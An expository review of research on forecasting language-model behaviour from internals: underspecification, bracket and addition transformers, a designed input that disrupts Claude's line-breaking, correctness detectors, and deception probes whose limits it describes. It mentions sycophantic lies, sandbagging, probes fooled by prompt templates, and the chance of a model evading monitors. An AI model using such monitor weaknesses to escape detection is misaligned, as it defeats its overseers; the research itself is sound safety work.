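In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. On new examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

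The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that uses the shortcut will answer "yes". On swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. On passive sentences, where "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, no copy scored above 4%.

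Anyone who had tested one copy on the passives could have forecast how the other 99 would do, but testing it on the swaps would have revealed little about the others. Neither the training examples nor the ordinary test scores explained why the copies differed on the swaps.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. A model f has an expected error on familiar data of

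R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where ℓ measures how far the output f(x) is from the correct answer y. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the lowest possible R. Ordinary testing estimates only R, so it can't distinguish between them. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, in which the training data reward the wrong rule and every well-trained model learns it. The passives look like a structural failure and the swaps like underspecification.

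In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The classifiers that did slightly better on ordinary photographs were not reliably better on the pixelated ones. They found similar variation in models that classify medical images. When ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease were tested on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training, accuracy varied more between copies than it did on the standard test.

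As a remedy, they propose testing models explicitly for the behaviour that matters, which requires suitable inputs. When those inputs aren't available, looking inside the model might help. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 paper, describes later work on the 100 copies of BERT. The copies that used syntax lay in a different basin from those that used the shortcut. A basin is a region of weight space where the loss is low, and the loss was higher between the two. The difference between the rules is therefore visible in the weights, but someone would still have to find out which basin goes with which rule.

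### Brackets that fit two rules

Li and colleagues made underspecification the basis of an experiment in forecasting. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false, using data that fitted two different rules. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets in the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing brackets. For a string of n symbols, the rules are:

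- the *counting* rule, which labels the string true if o(n) = c(n);
- the *nesting* rule, which labels it true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The nesting rule is the usual test of whether brackets match because it forbids closing an unopened bracket. The rules give different results for the string `)(()`.

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
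| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened so far, o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closed so far, c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule labels it true. By position 3, it has two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the nesting rule labels it false. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation.

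In the training data, every true example satisfied both the nesting rule and the counting rule, and every false example had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it satisfied neither. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The new strings all had equal numbers but bad nesting, a combination absent from the training data. A model that followed the nesting rule would label them all false, and one that followed the counting rule would label them all true.

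The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training). Each combination had 15 versions with different random seeds. On the new strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, and 61 of these had one layer. Only three followed the nesting rule perfectly, and 28 agreed with it at least 90% of the time. Most models were somewhere in between, so it is often only approximately true to say that a model follows the nesting rule.

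Eighteen models instead labelled a new string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled about half of the false ones. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that these models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

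### What the attention heads predicted

Each model gives its answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined how strongly each head attends from this marker to every bracket. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold on its attention weights separates the violations from the other positions. For example, if a head gives position 3 in the string above a weight of 0.4 and no other bracket more than 0.15, any threshold between these values picks out the violation. The head would also count if the violation were below the threshold and every other position above it.

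A head counted as hierarchical if it tracked violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions. Nearly all such heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always give more attention to violations than to other positions. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string has more closing brackets than opening ones, and otherwise favour the other positions.

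A model can label familiar strings correctly by counting, without tracking violations. Li and colleagues therefore guessed that a model with a hierarchical head would apply the nesting rule to new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the new strings as the nesting rule requires. The absence of a hierarchical head was less informative, since 32% of the models that followed the nesting rule on most new strings didn't have one. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting even when it spreads its attention uniformly.

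Li and colleagues also tested the forecast on models held out from the analysis and compared it with two alternatives. One used five general statistics of the attention on familiar strings, such as the largest weight, none specific to nesting. The other used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). The table gives the AUC-ROC for identifying the models that follow the nesting rule, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

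| Basis of the forecast | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out models with an unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the first column, the researchers repeatedly fitted the forecasts on 150 randomly chosen models and tested them on the other 120. Forecasts from the training settings, which don't require looking inside the model, did best, partly because one-layer models never learn nesting. For the second column, they held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay. Forecasts from the training settings were then nearly useless, while forecasts from internals lost accuracy but still worked. The second column is closer to the practical problem, because a developer's next model will usually have some new setting.

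The models' internals also helped predict behaviour among models with the same settings. In every multilayer setting where behaviour varied widely, at least three-quarters of the models with a hierarchical head agreed with the nesting rule more often than the typical model without one.

But the general statistics did slightly better than the heads in both columns. The attention on familiar strings evidently contains information about the rule. Knowing that a head tracks violations makes this information easier to understand, but it did not make the forecast more accurate.

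### From brackets to English questions

The second experiment used 79 transformers with about 19 million parameters each, trained to turn English statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the question begins with "Does". A model can find this word by taking either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same word for every familiar sentence, but they give different words for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where taking the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

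Li and colleagues looked for an attention head in the first three layers that gave the main clause's auxiliary more than 20% of its attention just before the model wrote the question. They counted a model as having one if the pattern appeared on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of them favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of all the models that favoured this rule, 85% had the head.

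These figures imply that a forecaster who relied on the head would have been right about 57 of the 79 models, or 72%. Most models favoured the main-clause rule, so someone who always guessed that rule would have been right about almost as many: 53, or 67%. The AUC-ROC, which doesn't reward guessing the more common outcome, was 0.76. All 79 models had the same training settings, so a forecaster couldn't have used the settings to tell the models apart.

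### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

The obvious explanation for the bracket results is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in a model to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. This ablation removes the heads' attention patterns and leaves everything else in place.

If the explanation were right, models with either type of head should have followed the nesting rule less well after the ablation. Models with violation-detecting heads did, but models with sign-matching heads generally followed it better, which suggests that these heads had been hindering use of the rule even though they predicted it. Ablating one head at a time gave similar but weaker results, and a different form of ablation gave the same pattern.

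For this comparison, the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. One likely reason is that heads can change type. Of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings, 25% consistently favoured violations on the new ones. A forecaster with only familiar strings would therefore have known that sign-matching heads predict nesting, but not whether a particular head would help or hinder it.

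Ablation on familiar strings would also have been a poor guide to behaviour on new ones. Evening out the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but substantially changed behaviour on new strings. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. A high correlation would have been hard to obtain with so little change on familiar strings. Even so, researchers running a standard localisation study would have ablated the heads on familiar strings, seen almost no damage and concluded that the heads were unimportant. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

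In the question experiment, the predictive heads seemed to have no causal role. Ablating them changed the models' preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and the models still performed perfectly on familiar sentences.

Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads could be by-products of learning to nest, or useful components that malfunction on new strings. The heads are probably not leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove leftovers and these heads are more common in models trained with it.

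### Whether a forecast needs a cause

Li and colleagues defend this kind of forecast with instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories exist to predict observations and needn't describe hidden causes. On this view, hierarchical structure inside a model only has to indicate how the model will behave. They point out that other sciences routinely use such correlations. For example, geneticists have linked red hair to a person's response to painkillers, and the link is informative even though dyeing the hair wouldn't change the response.

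They also argue that treating causal methods as the standard of understanding is not justified. An ablation result often fits several explanations, and a causal account of familiar data may not apply to new data. Their own ablations illustrate both problems.

The most practical objection is that a correlation across models requires many models. Li and colleagues could train hundreds because the bracket models had at most about 150,000 parameters, but a developer of a large commercial model may train only one at full size. The developer would have to find the correlation in small models and assume that it holds in the large one. The forecast became less accurate, falling from 0.85 to 0.73, when only the depth or weight decay was new. It could lose much more accuracy on a model with a different architecture, different training data and a million times as many parameters.

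A forecaster who doesn't know why a correlation holds also has trouble recognising when it will fail. A falling barometer predicts storms, but anyone who knows that it responds to air pressure will ignore it in a pressurised aircraft. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why the sign-matching heads predict nesting, so nobody can list the conditions under which they would stop.

The objection about numbers is weaker if the forecaster has a reason to expect the connection. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model which tracks violations has the information that the nesting rule requires and is more likely to use it. They didn't search thousands of patterns for one that happened to correlate with nesting. A forecaster could apply the same reasoning to a single model and use the population to check it. This is a reasonable basis for a forecast, although the success of the general attention statistics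 makes it harder to attribute the result to the reasoning.

Such reasoning also depends on knowing the possible rules. The researchers designed the data so that a model could succeed by counting or nesting, and they knew what each would look like. Even so, 18 models used a rule the researchers had not planned for. Someone who saw that these models lacked hierarchical heads could correctly predict that they would not nest, but not that they would look at the first symbol instead of counting. Li and colleagues accept that their method may be hard to extend to realistic tasks, where the possible rules are unknown, and to larger models, where a single head may matter less.

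### Designing an input to break a mechanism

A researcher who understands a mechanism can look for inputs that would make it fail, and needs only one model to do so. Lee and colleagues hope developers will use interpretability this way to write difficult tests before releasing a model. They contrast this with the sentence-inference task that BERT learned, where researchers found many of the shortcuts by trial and error.

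An early case involved the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. They knew that the circuit suppresses whichever name occurs twice, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to make the correct name occur twice as well. The model did worse, as they expected.

The forecast was right about the direction of the change but not its size, since the model kept about 60% of its preference for the correct name in similar tests by Nainani and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort, and that they don't fully understand why the sentences work.

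### Carries that travel too far

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) used a fuller account of a simpler model to predict one of its failures. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, using 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. The model outputs its answer from left to right, so it must produce the thousands digit before the hundreds, tens and units. People adding on paper work from right to left, so they already know each carry when they need it.

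According to Quirke and Barez, the model works out the thousands digit as follows:

1. One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
2. A second head checks whether the hundreds digits add up to 10 or more, which produces a carry, or to exactly 9, which passes on a carry from the tens.
3. A third head checks whether the tens digits add up to 10 or more.
4. The MLP block combines the three results.

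This procedure does not use the units. In 45 + 55, the units produce a carry and the tens add up to 9, so the carry passes through them to the hundreds. The corresponding procedure for the hundreds digit uses the tens and units, so the model can get this right. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units has to pass through both the tens and the hundreds to reach the thousands. The procedure for the thousands digit uses the hundreds, which add up to 9, and the tens, which produce no carry of their own, so the model should miss the 1 at the front of 1000.

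The model did have low loss on sums of the first kind and high loss on sums of the second. If all digits are equally likely, a carry passes through two or more consecutive columns in only about 1.4% of five-digit sums. The model's average score on random sums could therefore be excellent despite this failure, but someone who knew the procedure would know which sums to test.

It is less clear how much of this forecast came from looking inside the model. Quirke and Barez first listed the subtasks that any correct method of addition must perform, and the hardest was handling long chains of carries. They say they predicted the failure by analysis and then confirmed it, but they present the model's loss on these sums before their detailed account of the heads. Researchers can also find such weaknesses by testing alone. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all of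 the models' failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, with at least two in a row.

A forecaster who concluded from such tests that transformers can't handle long carries would also make mistakes. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines later models that pass a carry through several digits, and traces how the carry reaches the answer. Quirke and Barez's model fails because of the procedure it uses, so there is no reason to expect the same failure in a model that uses a different one.

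### A visual illusion for a language model

The most striking deliberately induced failure was in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on the J-space, investigated how the model determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens of varying length without any visual layout, so it has to keep count of the characters.

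In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line, and it gives this a probability of 0.79. The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional space. Certain attention heads compare this position with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and later components compare that estimate with the length of the next word. When the researchers replaced the model's count with the average activation for a different count, its decision about the line break changed accordingly.

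Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what the important heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the characters @@, which mark the start of a section in git diffs, a format that programmers use to list changes to code. The model may need to start counting from there. The researchers reasoned that @@ might disturb the count in ordinary prose, so they inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the @@, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a new line.

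To test whether any odd insertion would do this, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. Most moderately reduced the probability of a new line, but it remained the most likely continuation. A few disrupted it substantially, and most of these were also code symbols or separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects. The illusion also worked when the researchers directly asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

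This is closer than the other designed failures to the kind of forecast that premises 1 to 4 describe. The researchers used a tested account of what the components compute to choose an unfamiliar input, and correctly expected its effects on the heads and on the answer. They could do so because they had studied the heads outside the line-breaking task. If they had studied only fixed-width prose, they would have described these heads as attending to line breaks and had no reason to suspect @@.

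Trying all 180 insertions, without examining any component, would have found several disruptive pairs and taken only 180 short runs of the model, so knowing the mechanism saved little work for two-character insertions. It would save more if the disruptive input were a long or unusual passage that a random search would be unlikely to find, but the study did not test that.

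## Detecting wrong answers from internal signals

The researchers who disrupted Claude's line breaks chose the unusual input themselves, but a developer can't study in advance every kind of unusual input that users will provide. A more modest aim is to detect, while the model is in use, which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers using mechanisms located in earlier research. They reasoned that a model which keeps getting a task right probably has a systematic way of doing it, and that if it uses the same method on a new input, its answer is probably right too. They therefore identified the mechanism on familiar inputs, then checked whether the model still used it on each new input. This tests premise 3, that the components keep their role, on each input instead of assuming it.

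### Checking an answer by transplanting a variable

One of their tasks asks Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item costs between two amounts, such as $5 and $9. Earlier research on another model had proposed that it makes two checks:

- P is true if the price is above the lower bound;
- Q is true if the price is below the upper bound.

The answer is "yes" if P and Q are both true. Huang and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search to locate both checks at the whole-number part of the item's price, with P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12.

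Suppose a user asks about an item at £7, with bounds of £5 and £9, and the model answers "yes". *Counterfactual simulation* tests this answer as follows:

1. Infer the variables from the answer. If the model used the two checks, "yes" implies that P and Q were both true.
2. Choose a verified example, meaning a familiar prompt that the model answered correctly, in which only P is false. An item at $2 with bounds of $5 and $9 will do, and the model's answer is "no".
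3. Run the verified example again, but replace the part of its activations that encodes P with the same part from the pound prompt.
4. See whether the answer changes to "yes", as it should if the pound prompt carried a true P.
5. Repeat this with other verified examples, and test Q in the same way with items that cost too much.

Let b₁ to b_k be the verified examples, y_i the answer expected from b_i after the swap, and v(x) the value that the new input x supplies for the variable V. The score is then

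score(x) = the share of the k examples for which M(b_i | do(V = v(x))) = y_i

If 19 of 20 swaps give the expected answer, the score is 0.95. If only 11 do, it is 0.55, and the original answer is more suspect. Using many examples keeps one unusual example from deciding the result. A "no" is harder to test, because it implies only that at least one check failed. The model also seems to skip the second check and answer "no" if the first one fails.

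This procedure doesn't compare the answer with the truth. Suppose the item costs £12, and the model wrongly but firmly computes that this is below £9. Transplanting Q will then produce the expected "yes" in the verified examples, and the wrong answer will get a high score. The method can catch answers that don't follow from the located variables, or follow only weakly, but it can miss errors the model makes in computing those variables.

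*Value probing* avoids the extra runs. It trains a simple classifier on verified examples to read the variable's value from the located directions, and uses the probability of the most likely value as the score. If the classifier gives 0.97 that P is true, the model has probably computed a definite result for the check. If it gives 0.55, the activations lie between the two familiar cases or outside both. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when a model seldom makes mistakes.

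### Ten shifted settings

The other four tasks were to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence (the indirect-object task), name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways that should not affect how to solve it, and they chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. "Out of distribution" here means unlike the prompts they used for localisation.

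They compared their methods with two that need no localisation. The first, confidence, is the probability that the model gives to the first tokens it generates. The second, the last-token probe, is a classifier that uses the activations at the end of the prompt and is trained on right and wrong answers to familiar prompts. The table gives the AUC-ROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

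| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: other currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Prices: typos | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names: reworded prompt | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
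| Cities: other language | 90% → 86% | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: unusual examples | 90% → 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exams: other option labels | 65% → 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Exams: distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

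Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings. The exceptions were the exams with new option labels and the longer Harry Potter passages, where a different confidence score, based on the answer tokens, reached 0.931. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier baselines. This seems to mean percentage points, since the confidence column averages 0.72 and the counterfactual simulation column averages 0.86.

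The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Choosing the best competing method for each setting with hindsight gives an average of 0.80. Counterfactual simulation also benefited from rules that the researchers wrote for recognising the answer in the model's output. A version that uses only the probabilities of the first tokens averages 0.81. Value probing averages 0.75, not much better than confidence.

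To measure what localisation adds, we can keep the method the same and change only where it is applied. Huang and colleagues trained the ordinary probe on the last token and, separately, on the located variables. Its average was 0.71 on the last token and 0.78 on the located variables. The whole gain came from the tasks involving prices, names and cities. In the other two tasks, the located variable was at the last token, so the two probes used nearly the same information.

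Localisation was often unnecessary on familiar prompts. The last-token probe scored 0.955 on prices and 0.940 on Harry Potter, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.907 and 0.919. But the probe had evidently learned something about familiar price questions that stopped being informative when the currency changed.

Confidence also worked well when the shift was small. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues put two cities from the same country at the start of the prompt, then asked about a city elsewhere. With Vietnamese cities, accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence score matched counterfactual simulation at 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

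Huang and colleagues conclude that confidence scores work better on tasks that rely on memorised facts, such as the cities and exams, but their results only partly support this. Confidence scores narrowly beat counterfactual simulation on familiar exam questions (0.810 to 0.785), but not on the cities. The exams cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism the researchers could specify was the one for choosing among the options, which gives little indication of whether the model knows the subject.

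Variables with strong causal effects were also not always good predictors of correctness. On familiar inputs, directions with higher interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps with the expected result) generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as this accuracy approached 1. Some early-layer representations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes these variables correctly whether or not its answer is right, so they don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

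### A check in use

Both methods need the model to process the new input, and counterfactual simulation also needs the model's answer. A developer could therefore run them as checks while the model is in use. This use avoids part of the extrapolator's circle, because a developer deciding whether to trust an answer can run the model first. The methods don't help someone decide whether to release the model, because they can't show in advance how it will handle a new kind of question.

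Even as a check, a method with a good AUC-ROC can raise many false alarms. Huang and colleagues tested their methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but on the longer Harry Potter passages the model was right 96% of the time. If a threshold caught 80% of the wrong answers and flagged 20% of the right ones, then among 1,000 answers it would flag 32 of the 40 wrong ones and 192 of the 960 right ones, so six out of seven flags would be false alarms.

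The tests also covered a favourable kind of shift, because in every case the task kept its structure and the researchers already had at least part of an algorithm for it. If a user instead asks whether a price is within 10% of another price, the two checks no longer define the right answer, and there is no reason to expect the score to be much help in detecting wrong answers. Huang and colleagues accept that someone has to propose the algorithm first, and hope that automated methods will reduce this work.

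### An independent test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied the same two methods to a less tidy task. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each program was correct, answering only "yes" or "no". The causal variable was the model's internal verdict. Campos et al. checked whether that verdict agreed with the result of running tests on the program.

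The researchers fitted each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on new problems in another. The table gives average AUC-ROC.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Last-token probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
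| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best method without localisation by 0.042 on average, a small but statistically significant lead. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. When Campos and colleagues fitted the predictors on programming-contest problems and tested them on practical tasks that call software libraries, both causal methods scored below 0.5 for Qwen3-Coder, while confidence scored 0.552. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program was correct, rather than whether the model had judged it correctly.

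The gain for Qwen3-Coder came from the located directions, which scored between 0.70 and 0.75 in a new language, while random sets of the same number of directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61. Adding the swaps did not improve on reading the directions alone. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that counterfactual simulation did much better than value probing.

In gpt-oss, the directions that reliably controlled the model's verdict did not help predict whether it was correct. At three layers, swapping the located directions changed the verdict as intended in over 90% of cases, but value probing there scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random directions. Directions at earlier layers were more informative, even though swapping them succeeded much less often. Directions that control a verdict may simply carry it to the output, which they can do equally reliably whether it is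 right or wrong.

All the predictors depended in large part on the difficulty of the problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the trained methods averaged about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder in a new language. In a separate test of predicting whether programs would pass, a probe given only the problem did as well on familiar languages as one given both the problem and the code (0.891 and 0.886). Such predictors can help decide which problems need more checking, but they are much less useful for choosing between two attempts at the same problem.

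Agreement among several attempts, which also requires no localisation, did no better. The measure was how widely the model's final activations spread across its attempts. It scored 0.504, about chance, at identifying the contest problems that Qwen3-Coder usually solves, while confidence scored 0.877.

### Estimating accuracy for a whole set

For some decisions, a developer needs only the proportion of new answers that will be wrong. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers on familiar and shifted data. Classifiers that did better on familiar images also did better on shifted ones, and the relationship was close enough to estimate accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on familiar ones. It held across architectures, training settings and amounts of training data, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions of images and for a dataset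 of tissue samples.

This trend is compatible with the results for the 100 copies of BERT, which scored nearly the same on familiar inputs and very differently on swapped sentences. A trend across models of widely varying quality can predict that a much better model will also do better on shifted data, but it may not predict which of 100 equally good copies will fail.

Fitting the trend requires correct labels for the shifted data, at least for some models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way round this. Across many neural networks, the rate at which two models agree follows nearly the same line as accuracy does:

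accuracy_new ≈ a · accuracy_familiar + b

agreement_new ≈ a · agreement_familiar + b

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can use it to estimate a and b. In an invented example, one pair of models agrees on 90% of familiar inputs and 70% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 55%. Then a is 1.5 and b is −0.65, so a model with 85% accuracy on familiar inputs should have about 62.5% accuracy on the new ones. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal, but a developer can check whether agreement follows a line before relying on it.

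Such an estimate requires several models and a sample of new inputs, and doesn't require knowing how any of the models works, so localisation adds nothing obvious to it. But the estimate doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so a developer who wants to withhold doubtful answers would still need a signal for each answer.

### Detectors of truth and deception

With a detector that worked on any topic, researchers would not need to know the algorithm for each task. They have trained many probes to detect false statements from a model's activations. If models represented truth the same way for every kind of statement, a probe trained on one kind should work on others.

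The evidence on this is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers generally fail on new tasks, and that different tasks use nearly perpendicular directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes in Llama-3.3-70B transferred much better between statements true by definition, empirically, logically, ethically or within a work of fiction. Their probes failed, scoring about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

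The probes also failed when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on those prompts scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, which suggests that it had learned to detect what the user expected to hear. But a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them. The model therefore has directions that indicate truth across these kinds of data, but training on only one kind doesn't single them out, because a probe can't distinguish truth from other features that vary with it in that data.

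Ying and colleagues explained almost all of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) by measuring how closely two probes point in the same direction, after weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it. This measure can't yet forecast transfer because it requires a probe trained on the new kind of data, and anyone who had that probe could use it instead.

Transfer between topics can also look better than it is. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history in a small Qwen model, but the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template the prompts shared. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) supports this concern. In 29% to 41% of its "deceptive" examples, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer despite an instruction to deceive. The probes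 scored these examples the same as successful lies, so they were detecting the instruction.

A probe can fail in a new context even when the information it was meant to detect is still there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes fitted on data where the true answer always matches the answer the model is told to give, which makes it impossible to tell from that data which of the two a probe has learned. A probe fitted on mixed contexts recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations, so the information was present. The original probes may have been detecting features related to the output instead. Training data seems to matter more than probe design. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, all linear, and identifies the composition of their training data as the biggest difference between them.

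### Choosing which directions to read

These failures suggest that a probe must be kept from using directions that happen to work on its training data. Localisation is one way to choose directions, but there are others. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most. They had a language model compare the examples that activated each component most and least, and score how closely the contrast resembled deception in general. Probes restricted to the highest-scoring components transferred better to new datasets. They closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained directly on the new data for reports of insider trading, and 25% for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

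This selection used no interventions, so a direction needn't have a known causal role to be useful. Ying and colleagues report that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers, while steering along the most general direction made it slightly worse. The model apparently didn't rely on that general direction to answer, even though it was the signal that transferred best. Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. This result counts against that as a general rule, as do the attention heads that predicted nesting in the bracket models while working against it.

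Localisation has a clearer advantage when researchers can write down what the model should compute. The two checks on a price determine which answer each swap should produce, so researchers can test a candidate direction against something other than its success on the training data. The steps of a lie are much harder to write down, and a causal search that starts only from examples labelled "honest" and "deceptive" could pick out the instruction to deceive, as the probes did.

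Detectors that trace the whole computation also depend on familiar data. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) maps how features inside a model contribute to each step of its written reasoning, then trains a classifier on the structure of these maps. The classifier predicted which steps were wrong, and interventions guided by the maps corrected some faulty reasoning. But the patterns that marked an error were highly specific to the kind of task, so a developer would probably need labelled errors from each new kind of task before trusting the detector on it.

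## What a deployment safety claim needs beyond localisation

A detector that catches most wrong answers greatly helps someone who would otherwise have to check every answer. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to claim that a model is safe, because the few wrong answers it misses may include the harmful ones. Premise 5 therefore requires the forecasts to cover the inputs and behaviours that matter in use.

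Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to justify deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments for AI. It considers a mathematical guarantee of safety probably infeasible and aims instead for a clear, checkable argument that ideally bounds the probability of catastrophe.

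A developer can argue that a model *cannot* cause a given harm, that it *will not*, or that people *would notice in time* to stop it. Each claim concerns one factor in the probability that a task ends in harm:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(acts | able) × P(not stopped | able and acts)

Suppose a model can cause harm in half of its tasks, acts on that ability in one of every thousand such tasks, and evades the monitors in a tenth of the cases where it acts. The probability of harm is then 1 in 20,000 per task, so ten million tasks would produce 500 harmful outcomes on average.

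Rates this low are hard to verify with ordinary testing. If 3,000 tests drawn at random from real use produce no harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows for up to 10,000 harmful outcomes in ten million tasks. Interpretability is appealing partly because it might support claims about untested inputs. But a circuit that recovers 87% of a model's performance, or a detector with an AUC-ROC of 0.86, falls far short of this precision.

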